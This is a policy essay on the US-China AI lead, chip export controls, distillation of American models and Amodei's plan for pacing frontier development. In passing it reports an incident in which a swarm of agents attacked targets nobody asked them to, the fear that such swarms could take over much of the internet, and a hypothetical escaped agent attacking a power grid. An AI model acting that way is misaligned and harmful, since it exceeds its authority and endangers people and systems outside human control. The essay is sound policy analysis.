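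If a dictatorship held the same lead, the chance of permanent dictatorship would start at 100%, so it seems better for even a badly flawed democracy to hold it. But this assumes the yearly risk is fixed, and a lead might raise it by giving a few people AI that nobody else could match. If the risk were 3% a year, the chance of permanent dictatorship after 50 years would be 78%. The argument from correction therefore supports a democracy that limits its own government before it gets far ahead much more strongly than one that plans to write the rules afterwards.

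The reply would be much weaker if a president defied a final court ruling on AI without consequence, or if the new Congress failed to find out what happened in Minab despite its power to demand documents. The most serious blow would be a government using AI to replace the officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order before the law required the AI to refuse it too. Elections would probably continue for a while, but a president who lost one might be able to stay in office without anyone's help.

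## Can the lead be kept, and can it buy time for safety?

Chinese laboratories were roughly half a year behind American ones in late 2026. A lead of that size lets an American company delay a training run by a few weeks, as Anthropic did in November. Aschenbrenner had in mind a much longer lead of two years, with six months of it set aside for testing. Whether democracies can be more cautious without losing their lead depends on how much they can extend it and how much of it a slowdown would use up.

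### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated the gap at six to seven months. It started from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. But Epoch counts from a model's public release, and American companies often hold back their best models for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this.

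The article then estimates how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow American work, using a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which, based on past experience, should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months for China. ChinaTalk suspects that followers save a little more time by buying training data late and cheaply and by copying methods that others have already tested. It therefore estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without any such help.

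The institute's figures imply a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The answer depends heavily on whose compute one counts. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the whole United States had less than five times as much compute as China in October 2025. Compute alone would then give a lead of about seven months, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. The ratio between leading laboratories is probably the better measure, but China's dependence on American work is still much less certain than the size of the gap.

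Other estimates of the gap are mostly close to ChinaTalk's. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put it at three to six months in May 2025. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Trump claimed a longer lead in September, telling reporters it was at least a year and maybe a year and a half, according to CBS News.

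In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, the lead is 12 to 24 months. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute, which gives a lead of 11 months by the rule above. By that rule, a 24-month lead would require 167 times China's compute, so more chips alone would not be enough to reach the top of Anthropic's range. The company argues that better AI will also help find better methods, so an advantage in compute will compound.

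### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China's own industry cannot yet fill the gap. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by smuggling chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips abroad was easier, because the law covered their sale but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance could train models in South-East Asia on chips they were not allowed to import. Chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according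 to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The Commerce Department also licensed the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Many of the chips may never have reached those companies. Beijing effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to make companies buy Chinese chips, and Mint reports that a large number are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

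American policy tightened abruptly in November 2026 after the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

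On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres, and that suppliers must find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took two months, would have taken more than five on that many chips. North Korea is one of the restricted countries, but the 16 chips it would need to run a good published model are far below the limit.

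The rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that selling computing time was outside its rules, and that it had asked Congress for a new law on the subject. Congress may soon supply one. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

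- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restrict renting them abroad.
- The Match Act would further limit sales of chipmaking machines, and make companies get American permission to service the restricted ones China already has.
- The Chip Security Act would require some way of tracking advanced chips after they leave the country.

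The new rule is likely to hurt small laboratories most. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad, and expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all of that compute, according to an insider quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and income from other businesses. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the full effect will not show before then.

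### Copying American models

Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model. American companies block users in China, so those copying the models open thousands of fake accounts or buy access from resellers. Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, 151 million of them in a single campaign it attributed to Alibaba.

American companies now hide most of their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training rival models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have reduced the amount of data that copiers collect by 90–99%. One insider told The Business Times that such safeguards were partly why Zhipu had missed its November date for GLM-5.5. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its gains to distillation.

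Coding will be harder to protect. When a model writes software for a customer, many of its commands run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record them. Someone copying the model can train on those commands and check the resulting code by running it. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese laboratories seem to have copied most in coding and are closest to the Americans there. Coding is also the ability that matters most if AI starts building its own successors, because AI research is mostly software work.

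### Do controls help China's chip industry?

A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and Huawei can use the money and experience to make better ones. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but the change could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

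Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s supports this, because a government that turns down chips it could buy will probably keep building its own industry whatever Washington does. China's progress has also been slow. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

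Both sides may be right about different years. If advanced AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a shortage of chips in 2027 matters much more than a stronger Huawei in 2032. If it takes until the late 2030s, the controls may have deprived the United States of its main means of pressure before that pressure was needed. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA he thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can manage long training runs at all.

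### Amodei's plan for slowing down

The most prominent plan for using some of the lead for safety comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

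The first of his three steps would put outside evaluators in every frontier company, with much the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democracies would jointly limit the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments, but only as far as they could check that everyone complied.

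Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without falling behind. With a lead of six to 12 months, they can't gain a year or two by slowing down unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

At the end of November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five parts of the proposed law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block dangerous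 ones. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

The other two parts would slow development directly. After building a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these to limits on compute, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

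Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It put off training its next model from November to January and has barred new frontier models from helping with research on their successors for 14 days. The six-week delay sacrifices about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead if competitors don't do the same. Representative Greg Casar thinks these steps are far too little. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, by contrast, objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check.

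### If American laboratories used less compute

ChinaTalk's author examines two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what goes into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. The author concludes that this would cost a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. The institute's figures show roughly how this works:

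| Change | American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months |
| American laboratories give up half their compute | 8 times | 9.8 months |
| They give up three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| Chinese laboratories lose the quarter they rent abroad | 21 times | 14.3 months |
| They lose smuggled chips too | 29 times | 15.8 months |

If China lost both its rented and its smuggled chips, American laboratories could give up half their compute and still have a lead of 12.6 months, barely less than before. A freeze would reduce the lead more than a single cut would. If American compute stayed the same while China's doubled every year, the lead would shrink by 3.25 months a year.

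The waiting period would also delay a company's research by less than its full length, because research would continue with the older model. If the new model made research 20% faster, the company would do in 90 days with the old model what it could have done in 75 with the new one, so it would lose 15 days. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose only 45 days. But it would lose time again with every new generation, and it would lose more as AI did more of the research.

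Chinese laboratories would also slow down somewhat if American ones did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies had less capable models, China would have less to distil or steal. MTS Live's *America First* adds that a laboratory that depends on following the leader may be unable to overtake when the leader slows down.

This argument gets weaker as American companies get better at stopping distillation, because if China can't copy American models, it has no reason to slow down when America does. But China would then be 13 months behind rather than 6.5. The United States seems to have some room to slow down in either case, but it can't count on both the longer lead and China slowing down with it.

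### If they held models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies develop models at the same pace but must test them for longer before release. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January. If it releases the model at once, Chinese laboratories learn from it and match it in mid-July, 6.5 months later. If it holds the model back for six months, they can't start copying it until July and match it the following January. Without copying, they would have matched it by early February. The delay therefore increases the time between the American laboratory finishing the model and Chinese laboratories matching it from 6.5 months to 12.5, although the gap between publicly available models stays the same.

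A delay longer than about six and a half months gains nothing more, because Chinese laboratories would by then reach the same point without copying. The change would also look alarming at first, because about six months after it began, Chinese models would nearly match the best public American ones. Politicians might well demand an end to the delays.

Delaying release isn't really pacing, as ChinaTalk says. The laboratory's AI would keep improving in private and could keep helping to build its successor, so the delay does little to prevent loss of control through automated research. It would do more against misuse, since companies would have time to fix weak safeguards. But it would also leave a few people with sole access to the strongest AI for longer, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Giving outside evaluators full access from the start would reduce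 that danger.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

Trump believes in the largest lead and is among the least willing to use it to proceed cautiously. He thinks "whoever wins AI wins", and after meeting Xi in September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the same week that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan is what to do if China does not slow down.

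Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety is a bigger obstacle to slowing down than China's actual capability. Benchmarks consistently show China behind, but people still worry about its ambitions or its advantages in other fields, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. Trump's remarks fit this pattern well. A government could counter it by announcing in advance how many months of its lead it would give up, and for what purpose.

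The writer Stefan Bauschard complains that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more often than they show it. He has a point about small leads. Anyone who argues for taking risks with safety to stay ahead should be able to say what China could do if it were three months ahead that it couldn't do if it were three months behind, and why the United States couldn't undo it. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly have an answer, since they think even a small lead could become permanent. Most politicians who warn of losing to China don't say whether they believe this.

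Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that a single winner is unlikely. In 2025 the most popular model on the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. That is good evidence about the market for coding assistants, but weak evidence of what would happen if one laboratory automated its research and kept the results to itself.

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted that no American company would really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". He was quoted in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against his prediction.

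### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' announcements are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report, Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and had spent most of that time on the new name.

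The next talks were due in Shenzhen in mid-November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted the day before the Shenzhen summit that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

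A warning channel is still worth having. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked the other's power grid, a quick call might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. But the agreement sets no limits and grants no inspection rights.

### How anyone could check

Like countries, companies cannot safely slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that many people in the industry therefore want the government to verify that all the companies are slowing down at once. How hard this is to verify depends on what the companies have promised.

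A delayed release is the easiest promise to check, because everyone can see when a model comes out. Checking limits on compute requires counting chips. Nvidia once joined other companies in calling location tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November it said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can locate its chips. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country had 100,000 chips or a million. Sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about, and they could easily miss a well-hidden site.

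A rule about how a company uses its own model is much harder to enforce, because from outside, a data centre looks the same whether its AI is answering customers or designing its successor. So Amodei starts with embedded evaluators, modelled on the supervisors who work inside some banks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the idea but says that the companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

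That problem would be far worse between rival countries. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would be well placed to steal its methods, and Beijing would say the same of an American at DeepSeek. The researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested a partial solution in 2023. A laboratory would save copies of its model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would then pick a stretch of training between two copies at random and rerun it on computers both sides trusted, to check that the declared data and code turned one copy into the next. This could verify what went into a declared training run without giving foreign inspectors free access to the laboratory, but it could not show whether the researchers had used a forbidden model to come up with the code.
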